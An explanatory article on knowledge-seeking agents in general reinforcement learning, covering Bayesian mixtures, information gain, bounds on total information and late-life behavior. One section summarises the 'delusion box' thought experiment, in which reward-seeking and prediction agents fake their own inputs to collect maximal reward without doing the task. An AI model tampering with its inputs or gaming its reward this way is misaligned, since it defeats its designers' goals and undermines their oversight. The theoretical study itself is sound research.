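# Bounded total information gain and the late-life behavior of knowledge-seeking agents

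## Knowledge-seeking agents and how information is measured

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealized learner whose only goal is to gain information about its environment. The idea belongs to general reinforcement learning, the part of artificial intelligence theory that studies agents that start out knowing almost nothing about their environment. Most agents in this theory maximize reward, a number they receive with each observation. A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and values an action by how much it expects the result to narrow down which environment it is in.

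An agent with this goal can run out of things to learn. If it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can expect to remove no more than that amount, whereas a reward-seeking agent may keep receiving reward forever. How a knowledge-seeking agent acts when little remains to learn depends on what counts as information and on how the agent weighs information now against information later, so both need exact definitions.

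### The loop of action and observation

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) divides time into steps. At each step, the agent takes an action a and then receives an observation e. The history h is the full record of past actions and observations. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and the observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, after any history.

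An environment, or world, is a rule that gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each observation e after any history h and action a. It is deterministic if it always gives probability 1 to a single observation. The definition allows the next observation to depend on something that happened a million steps ago, and it allows worlds with traps that the agent can never leave.

The agent does not know the true environment but assumes that it belongs to a class of candidates. The class must be countable, meaning its members could be listed one after another, even if the list never ended. The class of all computable environments is countable because every computer program is a finite string of symbols. Leike considers it a weak assumption that the true environment is in a class this large.

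Over this class the agent holds a prior: a weight w(ν) for each environment, every weight positive and all of them adding up to 1. Averaging the environments with these weights gives the Bayesian mixture ξ, the agent's forecast of what it will observe:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), summed over all environments ν in the class.

(The history and the action are left out here to keep the line short.) When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

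w(ν | e) = w(ν) ν(e) / ξ(e).

An environment gains weight if it assigned the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. Aslanides (2016) compares this process to conjecture and refutation in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies a browser demonstration of these agents. An environment that assigned the observation zero probability is permanently ruled out. When the candidate environments are stochastic, most observations only shift weight among them without ruling any out.

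A made-up example with two candidates illustrates all the quantities that follow. A coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. Its mixture assigns heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. Suppose the coin lands heads. The weight of the two-headed coin rises to (1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3. If it had landed tails, that weight would have dropped to zero.

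### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a probability distribution p it is

Ent(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. The agent's even split between the two coins has an entropy of 1 bit; after one head, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, the entropy is 0.918 bits. Applied to the posterior, this number is the agent's remaining uncertainty.

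Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL-divergence, measures how far a forecast q falls short when the data really come from p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

The two-headed coin has a divergence of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits from the mixture's forecast of 3/4 heads, and the fair coin has a divergence of 0.208 bits. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The order of the distributions matters, so divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping the fair coin and the mixture gives 0.189 bits instead of 0.208.

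In this setting, mutual information is the amount of information an observation is expected to provide about which environment is the true one. It is the average of the divergences, weighted by the agent's beliefs: 1/2 × 0.415 + 1/2 × 0.208 = 0.311 bits for one toss of the coin.

The same number comes out by a different route. With probability 3/4 the agent sees heads and is left with 0.918 bits of uncertainty; with probability 1/4 it sees tails and is left with none. On average 0.689 bits remain of the original 1, a fall of 0.311. Aslanides derives the equality in general. He starts from the expected fall in entropy, replaces each posterior weight by its expression from Bayes' rule, and the mixture probability in front cancels. What is left inside the logarithm is the ratio of posterior to prior weight, which by Bayes' rule equals ν(e)/ξ(e), the very ratio inside the divergence. So

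expected information gain = Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ).

The gain is only an expected one, so a single observation can leave the agent less certain than before. If the agent had started with a weight of only 1/4 on the two-headed coin, its entropy would have been 0.811 bits, and a head would have raised it to 0.971 by moving the odds closer to even. Averaged over both outcomes, entropy still falls by 0.204 bits. It can never rise on average when the outcomes are weighted by the agent's own forecast, because divergences are never negative. That forecast may be poor, since an agent with a badly skewed prior computes its expected gain from that prior.

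### From the teacher's reward to knowledge

Work in this field usually starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more prior weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that such an agent is not fully autonomous, because a "teacher" has to supply the rewards that define its task. He also cited an earlier finding that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behavior. It may stop exploring because it expects to lose more reward than it would gain, and so never discover that it was wrong.

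Orseau's alternative is midway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the corresponding ideal for prediction, which forecasts a sequence but takes no actions. His agent acts only to explore its world as well as possible. It needs no teacher, and it never has to choose between exploring and using what it knows, because exploring is its only goal. Orseau proved that the agent's behavior converges to the optimum for a class of horizon functions (rules for how far ahead the agent looks).

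The 2011 agent worked only in deterministic environments. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined a successor, KL-KSA, for any countable class of random environments and any prior. They showed that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading into inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, whereas a reward-seeking Bayesian agent learns to predict how its own policy will fare but may stay wrong forever about actions it never takes.

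### Two value functions

The literature contains two main kinds of knowledge-seeking agent, which differ in what they count as information. Both evaluate a policy from the current step up to a final step m, taking the expectation E over the futures that the agent's own mixture predicts. Leike defines them as follows, in slightly simplified notation.

Entropy-seeking agent (Shannon-KSA): V = E[ −log₂ ξ(future observations | h, future actions) ]

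Information-seeking agent (KL-KSA): V = E[ Ent(posterior now) − Ent(posterior at step m) ]

The entropy-seeking agent collects observations that its mixture gave a low probability. An observation forecast at 1/2 is worth 1 bit, one forecast at 1/1024 is worth 10. The information-seeking agent collects reductions in its uncertainty about the environment, and by the equality above its value is also the belief-weighted divergence of the candidate environments from the mixture, computed over whole stretches of future observations. Everything else about the two agents can be the same. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with experiments, notes that in software they differ from the Bayesian reward-seeker only in the utility function. (A third agent in that survey, Square-KSA, resembles the entropy-seeking one but scores an observation by minus its forecast probability,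 without the logarithm.)

The two agents value one toss of the doubtful coin differently. The entropy-seeking agent values it at 0.811 bits, the entropy of the mixture's forecast of 3/4 against 1/4. The information-seeking agent values it at 0.311 bits. The half-bit difference is the average randomness that would remain even for someone who knew which coin it was, since the fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the agent gives it a weight of 1/2. In general, the value of a stretch of observations to the entropy-seeking agent is the expected information gain plus this average remaining randomness.

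Leike notes that the two definitions coincide for classes of deterministic environments, where there is no leftover randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) accordingly gives both agents the same guarantee, strong asymptotic optimality, in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

The one technical exception involves mixtures whose probabilities add up to less than 1, with the missing part standing for the chance that the world ends and no observation comes. Leike gives an example with two candidate environments and two actions. The first action has a 0.1 probability of yielding an observation that would identify the environment. The second has a 0.5 probability of yielding an observation, but it is the same one in both environments. The entropy-seeking formula gives about 0.432 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the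 agent takes the second and learns nothing. Leike therefore assumes, for both value functions, that the mixture's probabilities add up to 1.

### Discount factor and horizon

An agent that looks far ahead needs a rule for comparing a bit of information gained now with a bit gained later. Aslanides scores each step by the fall in entropy at that step, then adds up the scores with weights that shrink with delay. The most common choice is geometric discounting, which gives a gain k steps away a weight of γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below one. With γ = 0.9, a bit gained ten steps from now counts for 0.35 of a bit gained now.

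The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts gains. It can be a hard limit, with equal weights up to step m and nothing afterwards. Discounting has no sharp cutoff, so Leike uses an effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small fraction ε of the total weight remains. For geometric discounting with discount factor γ, this is the base-γ logarithm of ε, rounded up. If ε is 5 percent, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 29 steps and one of 0.99 gives 299. Geometric discounting keeps this number the same throughout the agent's life. If the weight of step t instead falls off as a power of t, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so an old agent plans further ahead than a young one.

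Leike defines both knowledge-seeking agents with a finite horizon because their values may grow without limit over an infinite one. Discounting can prevent this for both agents. A prior with finite entropy can also prevent it, but only for the information-seeking agent.

### Why knowledge is hard to fake

Much of the interest in these agents comes from a problem with reward. An agent that can control its surroundings may also control its own inputs, and then it can give itself the highest reward without doing the task. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau argued that an agent cannot plant new knowledge in its environment for itself to find, because it already knows what it would plant. He suspected that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

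The argument goes back to Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to replace any observation with another, and asked which of four agents would use it.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. It does so once its probability that such a box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not earlier, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. An agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations fakes those observations whenever this is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that earns utility for correct predictions programs the box to produce a sequence that is trivial to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because in that paper it tries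 to minimize the total prior weight of all environments still consistent with its history. Output from the box can confirm that the box exists, but the agent has to observe the real world to eliminate any of the many environments that contain a box and differ in what lies behind it.

Ring and Orseau offer this as a "statement" with supporting arguments, not a theorem. It concerns an ideal variant of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning agent to resemble that variant. It also rules out only consistent use of the box. The version of the agent also matters. Orseau conceded in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could fairly call this self-delusion.

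The case is stronger for the information-seeking agent. Suppose the agent programs the box to display a fixed picture. Every candidate environment then gives that picture probability 1, and so does the mixture, so all the divergences are zero, the posterior equals the prior, and the gain is exactly 0 bits. Subtler programs do no better than leaving the box alone. By the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, transforming an observation by a fixed rule can preserve or destroy what it reveals about its source but cannot add to it.

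This covers tampering with inputs and assumes that the agent's stored history and its use of Bayes' rule stay intact. Orseau said in the same interview that an agent would generally find it difficult to notice changes to its own memory. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as intended, though the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

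### The three-switch world

The reader can follow these agents by hand in a very small invented world. It contains three switches that never move, each independently up or down with equal probability. The agent has five actions. Three each read a different switch. The fourth watches a screen that shows the result of a fresh fair coin flip at every step. The fifth is to wait, which is always possible and produces a blank observation.

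The class has eight environments, one for each setting of the switches. Each has a prior weight of 1/8, so the prior entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The environments differ only in how the switches are set. In all eight, the screen shows heads or tails with probability 1/2 each, whatever came before, and waiting works the same way.

Reading a switch for the first time eliminates half of the remaining environments, so it gives exactly 1 bit, whichever way the switch is set. After one such reading, four environments and 2 bits of uncertainty remain; after two, two environments and 1 bit; after three, one environment and no uncertainty. Reading the same switch again gives no information. A coin flip on the screen has an entropy of 1 bit, but all the candidate environments assign it the same probabilities, so the weights do not change.

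| Action | Value to the entropy-seeking agent | Value to the information-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read an unread switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Read a switch again | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Watch the screen for one step | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Wait | 0 bits | 0 bits |

These values are for a single step, before discounting. The three unread switches are the only entries in the table that the agent can use up. The screen and the option to wait remain available at every step.

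## Why the total is bounded, and when it is not

An agent in the three-switch world can gain at most 3 bits, because after three readings it has nothing left to learn. More generally, if an information-seeking agent's prior has finite entropy, the total information it expects to gain is at most that entropy, under any policy and over any number of steps.

The bound has two short proofs. The first adds up the decreases in the agent's uncertainty over time. The second compares each candidate environment with the mixture. It takes slightly more work, but part of it still holds when the prior has infinite entropy.

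### Adding up the falls in entropy

Write w₀ for the prior and wₜ for the posterior after t steps. The gain at step t is the fall in entropy at that step, Ent(wₜ₋₁) − Ent(wₜ). Over m steps the gains add up to

[Ent(w₀) − Ent(w₁)] + [Ent(w₁) − Ent(w₂)] + … + [Ent(wₘ₋₁) − Ent(wₘ)].

Every entropy between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so all of them cancel. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) Averaging what is left over the futures that the agent's mixture predicts gives

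expected total gain = Ent(w₀) − E[Ent(wₘ)].

The entropy of a distribution over a countable class is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most Ent(w₀) for every m. No step has a negative expected gain, so the total never decreases as m grows. Since it also cannot exceed Ent(w₀), it converges to a finite value. Discounting multiplies each expected gain by a factor of at most 1, so it cannot increase the total.

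The equation also implies that an agent falls short of the limit by the amount of uncertainty it expects to have left. An agent that watches the screen forever in the three-switch world gains no information and keeps its 3 bits of uncertainty.

For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, the expected total information gain approaches the prior entropy of 1 bit. It is 0.311 bits after one toss, 0.717 after three, and 0.994 after ten. The remaining 0.006 bits come from the case where all ten tosses land heads, which leaves the agent nearly but not completely sure that the coin has two heads.

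### Comparing each environment with the mixture

The mixture is a weighted sum over environments, so the probability it gives to a history h is at least as large as any single term of that sum:

ξ(h) ≥ w(ν) ν(h), and therefore ν(h) / ξ(h) ≤ 1 / w(ν).

(The agent's own choices of action multiply both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels.) Taking logarithms and averaging over the histories that ν produces gives

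KL(ν ‖ ξ) ≤ log₂ (1 / w(ν)).

The bound holds for histories of any length. In the three-switch world, every environment has a weight of 1/8, so no environment can diverge from the mixture by more than 3 bits in total. Reading all three switches reaches this limit, because the true environment gives the result probability 1 and the mixture gave it 1/8 beforehand.

The last step is to average over the prior:

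Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ) ≤ Σ w(ν) log₂ (1 / w(ν)) = Ent(w).

The left-hand side is the expected information gain over the whole history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) state this equality for plans of any length in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* and credit it to Orseau and colleagues.

The two proofs are closely related. Since ν(h)/ξ(h) is the ratio of posterior to prior weight, the inequality drops only the term log₂ (1 / w(ν | h)), which is zero if the agent ends up certain of ν. The average of this term over ν and h is the expected final entropy, which is also what remains in the telescoping sum.

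### Expected gain and realized gain

The limit applies to an average over the futures that the agent predicts. A single run can exceed it, depending on how one measures the gain after the observation.

Suppose an agent gives one hypothesis a weight of 0.9 and its rival 0.1, and a single observation will settle which is true. The prior entropy is 0.47 bits. If the observation rules out the likelier hypothesis, the KL-divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones is log₂ (1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, about seven times the prior entropy. The agent gives this outcome a probability of 0.1. With probability 0.9, the observation confirms the likelier hypothesis and the divergence is only 0.15 bits. The expected divergence is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits, which equals the prior entropy and so exactly reaches the limit.

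The fall in entropy in this example is 0.47 bits whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. Entropy falls and divergences always have the same average, but they may differ on any one outcome. When the agent that gave the two-headed coin a weight of 1/4 saw a head, its gain was −0.16 bits measured by entropy and 0.08 bits measured by divergence. The falls in entropy telescope within each run, so their sum never exceeds the prior entropy, though individual falls can be negative. The sum of the divergences over a run has no such limit, and no divergence is negative.

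Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) proved in *Planning to Be Surprised* that information gains measured by divergence add up in expectation. The divergence from the prior that an agent expects after its next observation equals its current divergence plus the gain it expects from that observation. The proof relies on a basic property of Bayes' rule, that the agent's current posterior is the average of its possible next posteriors, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The equality generally fails once a particular observation has arrived, because the agent is no longer averaging over possible observations.

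They illustrated this with a simulation in which a learner drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, starting from a fairly firm prior that favored none of them. The sum of its one-step gains climbed steadily, while the divergence of its beliefs from the prior rose and fell because some samples pulled the beliefs back toward the prior. A wide gap opened between the two.

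In a small invented example, a coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent considers both equally likely, so its prior entropy is 1 bit. A head changes the probabilities of the two hypotheses to 0.8 and 0.2, a gain of 0.278 bits. If a tail follows, they return to even, which counts as a gain of another 0.322 bits. The one-step gains now total 0.6 bits, but the agent knows no more about the bias than it did at the start. In about one run in ten, the first two tosses cancel out and so do the next two, which brings the total to 1.2 bits, more than the prior entropy.

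Sun and colleagues conclude that information gains behave like ordinary rewards only when an agent is planning ahead. They also warn that the gains are additive because they are measured with KL-divergence, and may not be additive under other measures of information.

### The limit under the true environment

So far every average has used the agent's own mixture. An outside observer who knows the true environment μ would average over the histories that μ produces, which gives a much weaker bound.

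Let X be the sum, over a whole run, of the gains the agent expects at each step. X is never negative. Its average under the mixture is the weighted sum of its averages under all the candidate environments, and that sum is at least as large as the term for μ alone:

w(μ) E_μ[X] ≤ Σ w(ν) E_ν[X] = E_ξ[X] ≤ Ent(w), and therefore E_μ[X] ≤ Ent(w) / w(μ).

Cohen and colleagues use a version of this inequality to show that their agent, which explores more when it expects to learn more, explores less and less over time. Any finite bound is enough, because if a sum of non-negative terms has a finite average, its terms must shrink to zero with probability 1.

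The factor 1/w(μ) can be very large, and some of the increase is real. Suppose an agent faces a closed door. The room behind it is empty with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 it contains a panel of 20 unread switches, each equally likely to be up or down. The prior entropy is 0.28 bits, made up of 0.08 for whether the panel exists and 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 for the switch settings. Before opening the door, the agent expects to learn 0.28 bits in its entire life.

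If the panel is there, the agent expects 0.08 bits from opening the door and then 1 bit from each switch, for a total of 20.08 bits, or about 72 times the prior entropy. The formula's bound is far higher. One particular setting of the panel has a prior weight of about one in 100 million, and dividing the prior entropy of 0.28 bits by that weight gives roughly 29 million bits. Applying the same argument to all the panel worlds together gives a tighter bound of 28 bits for each, because their combined weight is 0.01 and they all yield the same total.

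The agent's forecasting errors have a much tighter limit. By the comparison with the mixture, the total divergence of the mixture from the true environment is at most log₂(1/w(μ)). For one setting of the panel, this limit is 26.6 bits.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's posterior weight on the true environment, w(μ), does not shrink toward zero, so 1/w(μ) does not grow without bound. Under the true environment, 1/w(μ) stays the same on average from one step to the next, which makes it a martingale. A martingale that is never negative stays bounded with probability 1. By a standard inequality, the probability that w(μ) ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most 1/10.

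The limit on how much information the agent actually gains assumes that the true environment is in the class. If it is not, its weight is zero and the inequality gives no limit. The limit on how much the agent expects to gain still holds, because it depends only on the agent's beliefs.

### Priors with infinite entropy

The natural prior over all computable environments gives each environment ν a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. This prior has infinite entropy.

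A simple family of worlds shows how the entropy can be infinite. In world n, a lamp lights up only at step n. A program for world n has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus about 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to mark where the number ends. The weight of world n is therefore at least some constant times 1/(n (log₂ n)²). Its contribution to the entropy is this weight times roughly log₂ n bits, or about 1/(n log₂ n). The sum of these contributions over all n grows extremely slowly but without limit. Some numbers have shorter programs than this estimate assumes, and their worlds contribute even more.

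With an infinite starting entropy, the telescoping proof subtracts infinity from infinity. Leike's definition of the information-seeking agent's value has the same problem because it is a difference of two entropies. The definition by divergences still makes sense, and the bound of log₂ (1/w(ν)) still holds for each environment separately. If the agent considers only the lamp worlds, it eventually sees the lamp light up, and its total divergence is finite in each world. The average over all these worlds is infinite because the improbable worlds where the lamp lights up late take so many bits to identify.

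Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the exponent. Their weights are 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some ε above zero, divided by a constant so that they add up to 1. The extra factor 2^(−εK) shrinks faster than K grows, and K × 2^(−εK) is never more than about 0.53/ε. The original weights 2^(−K) add up to at most 1 because, in the standard setup, no program is the beginning of another. The sum of K × 2^(−K(1+ε)) is therefore at most about 0.53/ε, and the entropy is finite. Cohen and colleagues say only that the change "facilitates analysis", but their proof that exploration dies out relies on it.

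The change makes the prior favor simple worlds slightly more. With ε = 0.01, the unnormalized weight of an environment that needs a 1,000-bit program falls by a further factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The finite limit depends on ε, which the designer picks. As ε approaches zero, the entropy grows without bound, although the set of possible worlds stays the same. So for this class, the total mainly reflects the prior rather than how much the world contains.

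### Parameters that vary continuously

A coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, so the class of possible coins is uncountable. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) that when the set of possible environments is continuous, its entropy is typically infinite. An agent that tosses such a coin forever can keep refining its estimate of the bias. Sun and colleagues give this example with a uniform prior over the bias, and find that the expected total gain after T tosses grows like log T. This growth is slow, reaching about 4.4 bits after a thousand tosses and 9.4 bits after a million.

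The exact figures are simpler for a Gaussian mean. Suppose an unknown number has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and each observation shows it with independent Gaussian noise, also of variance 1. After n observations the posterior variance is 1/(1 + n). The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the total gain is

½ log₂ (1 + n).

After 1,023 observations, the total information gain is 5 bits. The next observation adds ½ log₂ (1025/1024), or about 0.0007 bits. The total grows without bound, but each further bit requires about quadrupling the number of observations, so reaching 10 bits takes 1,048,575 observations.

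The telescoping proof fails here because it requires entropy to be nonnegative, and the entropy of a probability density can be negative. The agent's entropy starts at 2.05 bits, falls to −2.95 bits after 1,023 observations, and keeps falling as the density narrows.

For a smooth model with d parameters, the total information gained from n observations grows like (d/2) log₂ n, a standard result in statistics. The uncertainty about each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the volume of plausible parameter values shrinks by a factor of roughly n^(d/2). The information gained is the logarithm of that factor.

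Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, prove a related limit for robots and other physical systems with Gaussian noise. For each coordinate of the system's state, the information gained in one step is at most half the logarithm of 1 plus the ratio of the model's own uncertainty, expressed as a variance, to the noise variance. In the Gaussian mean example, this ratio is 1/1024 before the last observation, and the limit is exactly the 0.0007 bits given above. They also show that if the summed uncertainty along the robot's trajectories grows more slowly than the number of trajectories, the uncertainty goes to zero. The total information gain can therefore be infinite even though the gain from each new trajectory goes to zero.

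A discount factor can make the value of an endless supply of this kind finite, but Sun and colleagues show that it does not do so in every environment. Their example is an infinite row of slot machines in which machine n has n possible outcomes, so its first pull is worth about log n. More machines become available at each step, fast enough that the largest gain on offer at time t grows like e^(t²). No fixed discount factor shrinks these gains fast enough to keep their total finite. The example requires the set of possible observations to keep growing. If an agent can receive only k different observations, the expected gain from one step is at most log₂ k bits, and the discounted total is at most log₂ k / (1 − γ). With two possible observations and γ = 0.99, that limit is 100 bits.

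### Changing laws and new hypotheses

Whether a world whose laws keep changing supplies new information forever depends on what the agent's class treats as a separate environment. An environment may depend on the whole history, so a single environment can include changes in the laws. Suppose someone flips all three switches to the opposite position every 100 steps. An agent that knows this schedule still has only 3 bits to learn in total, because the settings at the start determine all the later ones.

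Suppose instead that fresh coin tosses reset the switches every 100 steps. There are two ways to model this world. If the environment is only the rule "reset at random every 100 steps", the switch positions are random events within a known world, and an agent that knows the rule gains no information by reading them. If each possible sequence of future settings counts as a different environment, every reset brings 3 new bits, an average of 0.03 bits per step for as long as the world lasts. This second class is uncountable, since there are as many endless sequences of settings as real numbers, and its entropy is infinite. The same choice arises for the screen, where each coin flip can also count as a fact about the world.

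In intermediate cases, the laws may change in ways the agent cannot foresee, but each change matters less than the last. If the k-th change adds bₖ bits of uncertainty about the environment, the total information gain remains finite as long as the bₖ have a finite sum.

An agent can also think of possibilities that were not in its class to begin with. Suppose it has read all three switches and has no uncertainty left, and then it considers for the first time that there may be a fourth switch behind the panel, equally likely to be up or down. Its entropy jumps from 0 bits to 1. Bayes' rule cannot produce this jump, because it never gives weight to a hypothesis that started with none. The telescoping sum still works between enlargements of the class, and each enlargement adds its own term:

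expected total gain = prior entropy + expected sum of the jumps − expected final entropy.

If an agent can add new hypotheses, a finite prior entropy is not enough to limit its total information gain. The jumps in entropy from new hypotheses also need a finite limit, which the agent cannot calculate in advance for ideas it has not had. An ideal agent that starts with all computable environments never needs to add hypotheses for a computable world, though it does need a prior like that of Cohen and colleagues to keep the entropy finite. This problem mostly concerns agents with limited memory and computing power, which have to start with a smaller class.

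### Choosing something smaller to learn

Lu and colleagues accept that the entropy of a realistic environment is infinite or far too large, and propose that the agent should learn only part of it. Their tutorial is about agents that pursue reward and must learn from limited data. If such an agent knows it will play one of K known arcade games, it needs at most log₂ K bits to identify the game, or at most 6 bits for 64 games. But a robot that could be placed in any physical setting faces an unmanageable number of variations.

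An agent that tries to remember everything it finds out about its environment will exceed any fixed memory, a problem that has been called the curse of knowledge. An agent that tries to find out everything may spend its life on irrelevant facts, which has been called the curse of curiosity. Bits measure only how improbable an event was, so an event that ruins the agent carries no more information than a trivial event of equal probability.

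Their solution is a learning target, a quantity χ that the designer wants the agent to learn about instead of the full environment, such as a good policy or the values of the available actions. A useful target must take only a modest number of bits to learn, as measured by the mutual information I(χ; environment). Knowing the target must also be enough for the agent to act with low regret, which is the reward it can expect to miss compared with the best policy.

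The finite limit then returns with a smaller number in it. If the agent never becomes less informed about the target on average, its gains of information about the target telescope and add up to at most I(χ; environment), even when the entropy of the environment is infinite. Lu and colleagues use this to limit regret. They define an information ratio, which is the square of the reward the agent sacrifices at a step divided by the information it gains per step. If this ratio never exceeds a constant Γ, the regret over T steps relative to the policy based on the target is at most

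√( I(χ; environment) × Γ × T ).

With the same Γ, the limit for a target that takes 100 bits to learn is one-tenth of the limit for a target that takes 10,000. The agent still incurs any regret the target policy has when the target is fully known, so a target that leaves out too much adds regret that learning the target can't remove.

Whether the total is bounded can depend on what the agent is trying to learn. If an agent learning the mean of a Gaussian cares only about whether the mean is positive or negative, the total information it can expect to gain falls from infinity to 1 bit. After 1,023 observations, its best guess about the sign is wrong about 1 percent of the time.

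Reward gives a reward-seeking agent a reason to prefer one target to another. A pure knowledge-seeker has no such reason, so its designer has to decide which facts count. The designer can choose a target that makes total information gain finite in almost any world, but the agent will then run out of things to learn sooner and have no incentive to learn anything outside the target.

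## What late life means for a knowledge-seeker

A knowledge-seeking agent can be late in its life either because it has little uncertainty left to resolve or because it will soon reach the step at which it stops counting information gains. Both conditions reduce the information the agent can still expect to gain, but either can occur without the other.

### Little to learn or little time

Suppose the agent in the three-switch world counts gains for 1,000 steps, all with equal weight. If it reads the switches immediately, it has nothing left to learn after step 3 and still has 997 steps to go. It could also wait 997 steps and then read the switches. Without a discount factor, this plan is equally good, since it also yields 3 bits. An agent that waits begins step 998 with three steps left and all 3 bits of its uncertainty.

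Each reading takes one step and gives 1 bit, so the most the agent can still gain, in bits, is the smaller of the number of unread switches and the number of steps left. With two unread switches and one step left, it gains 1 bit and ends its life with 1 bit of uncertainty.

Some agents never run short of time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* allows the last step that counts to depend on the current step. If that last step is always ten steps ahead, the agent has ten steps left at every age. Geometric discounting has a similar effect because its effective horizon never gets shorter. For these agents, late life can only mean that they have little left to learn.

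In a changing environment, an agent may remain uncertain until its time runs out. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) simulates foragers with a fixed budget of N time steps. Each forager chooses between two options, such as two patches of plants, without knowing which is more likely to yield a reward. It can spend time sampling, which gives a noisy clue and leaves the patches unchanged, or it can commit to one option and receive a reward or a punishment, which is also a noisy clue. After each commitment, the better option changes with probability ε.

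One kind of forager maximizes reward, and another maximizes the total information it gains over its budget. Barendregt and colleagues find the best plan for the information-seeking forager by working backwards from the end of the budget. They set the value of the last step to zero whatever the forager believes, because no information can come after it, and then calculate the value of each earlier step from the values of the later ones. A forager that considers both options equally likely at the last step, N, still has 1 bit of uncertainty but nothing more to gain.

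The changes also renew the forager's uncertainty. If ε is 0.1 and the forager is certain which option is better when it commits, it is only 90 percent sure afterwards, and its uncertainty rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. Each change creates a new fact to learn, as when coin tosses keep resetting switches, and only the budget limits the number of these facts.

### Uncertainty can rise again

Even in a fixed world, an agent's remaining uncertainty falls on average but can rise after a particular observation. Suppose an agent gives one hypothesis a weight of 0.99 and its rival 0.01, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty. It then sees evidence that is 99 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. The weights become equal and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit, so the most the agent can expect to learn is about twelve times what it was before.

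The agent gives the second hypothesis at most a 2 percent chance of ever reaching a weight of 0.5. It expects the hypothesis's average weight after any future evidence to remain 0.01, so the probability can't exceed 0.01/0.5. A test that is right 99 times in 100 comes very close to this limit, since the agent expects it to favor the second hypothesis, and so raise its weight to 0.5, with probability 1.98 percent. Otherwise the agent's uncertainty falls to 0.0015 bits, so the test's expected gain is 0.06 bits. But if the second hypothesis is true, the test favors it with probability 99 percent.

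A similar limit applies to any number of hypotheses. An agent with U bits of remaining uncertainty assigns a probability of at most U/L to its uncertainty ever reaching L bits. The agent in front of the closed door had 0.28 bits of uncertainty, and would have 20 bits if it opened the door and found the panel of switches. The limit on the probability of such a rise is 0.28/20, or 1.4 percent, and the agent gave the panel a probability of 1 percent.

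Leike notes that the information-seeking agent's value can change by any amount in a single step, and can rise as well as fall. For example, if a panel of n switches exists with probability 0.2/n, its settings add 0.2 bits to the prior entropy, however large n is. An agent that finds a panel of 1,000 switches goes from about 0.2 bits of uncertainty to 1,000 bits.

Low remaining uncertainty is therefore not always permanent, although zero uncertainty is, as long as the agent adds no new hypotheses. (An agent whose class omits the true world may also stay uncertain indefinitely because none of its hypotheses is right.)

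### Counting the informative steps

The bound on total information gain also limits how many steps can be informative. Let gₜ be the information the agent expects from its action at step t, given everything it has observed so far. This is never negative, and the expected sum of all the gₜ is at most the prior entropy. Every step with gₜ of at least e adds at least e to the sum, so

expected number of steps with gₜ ≥ e ≤ prior entropy / e.

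With a prior entropy of 20 bits and e = 0.01, the agent should expect at most 2,000 steps to offer 0.01 bits or more each. If it lives for a million steps, it should expect at least 998,000 of them to offer less than that.

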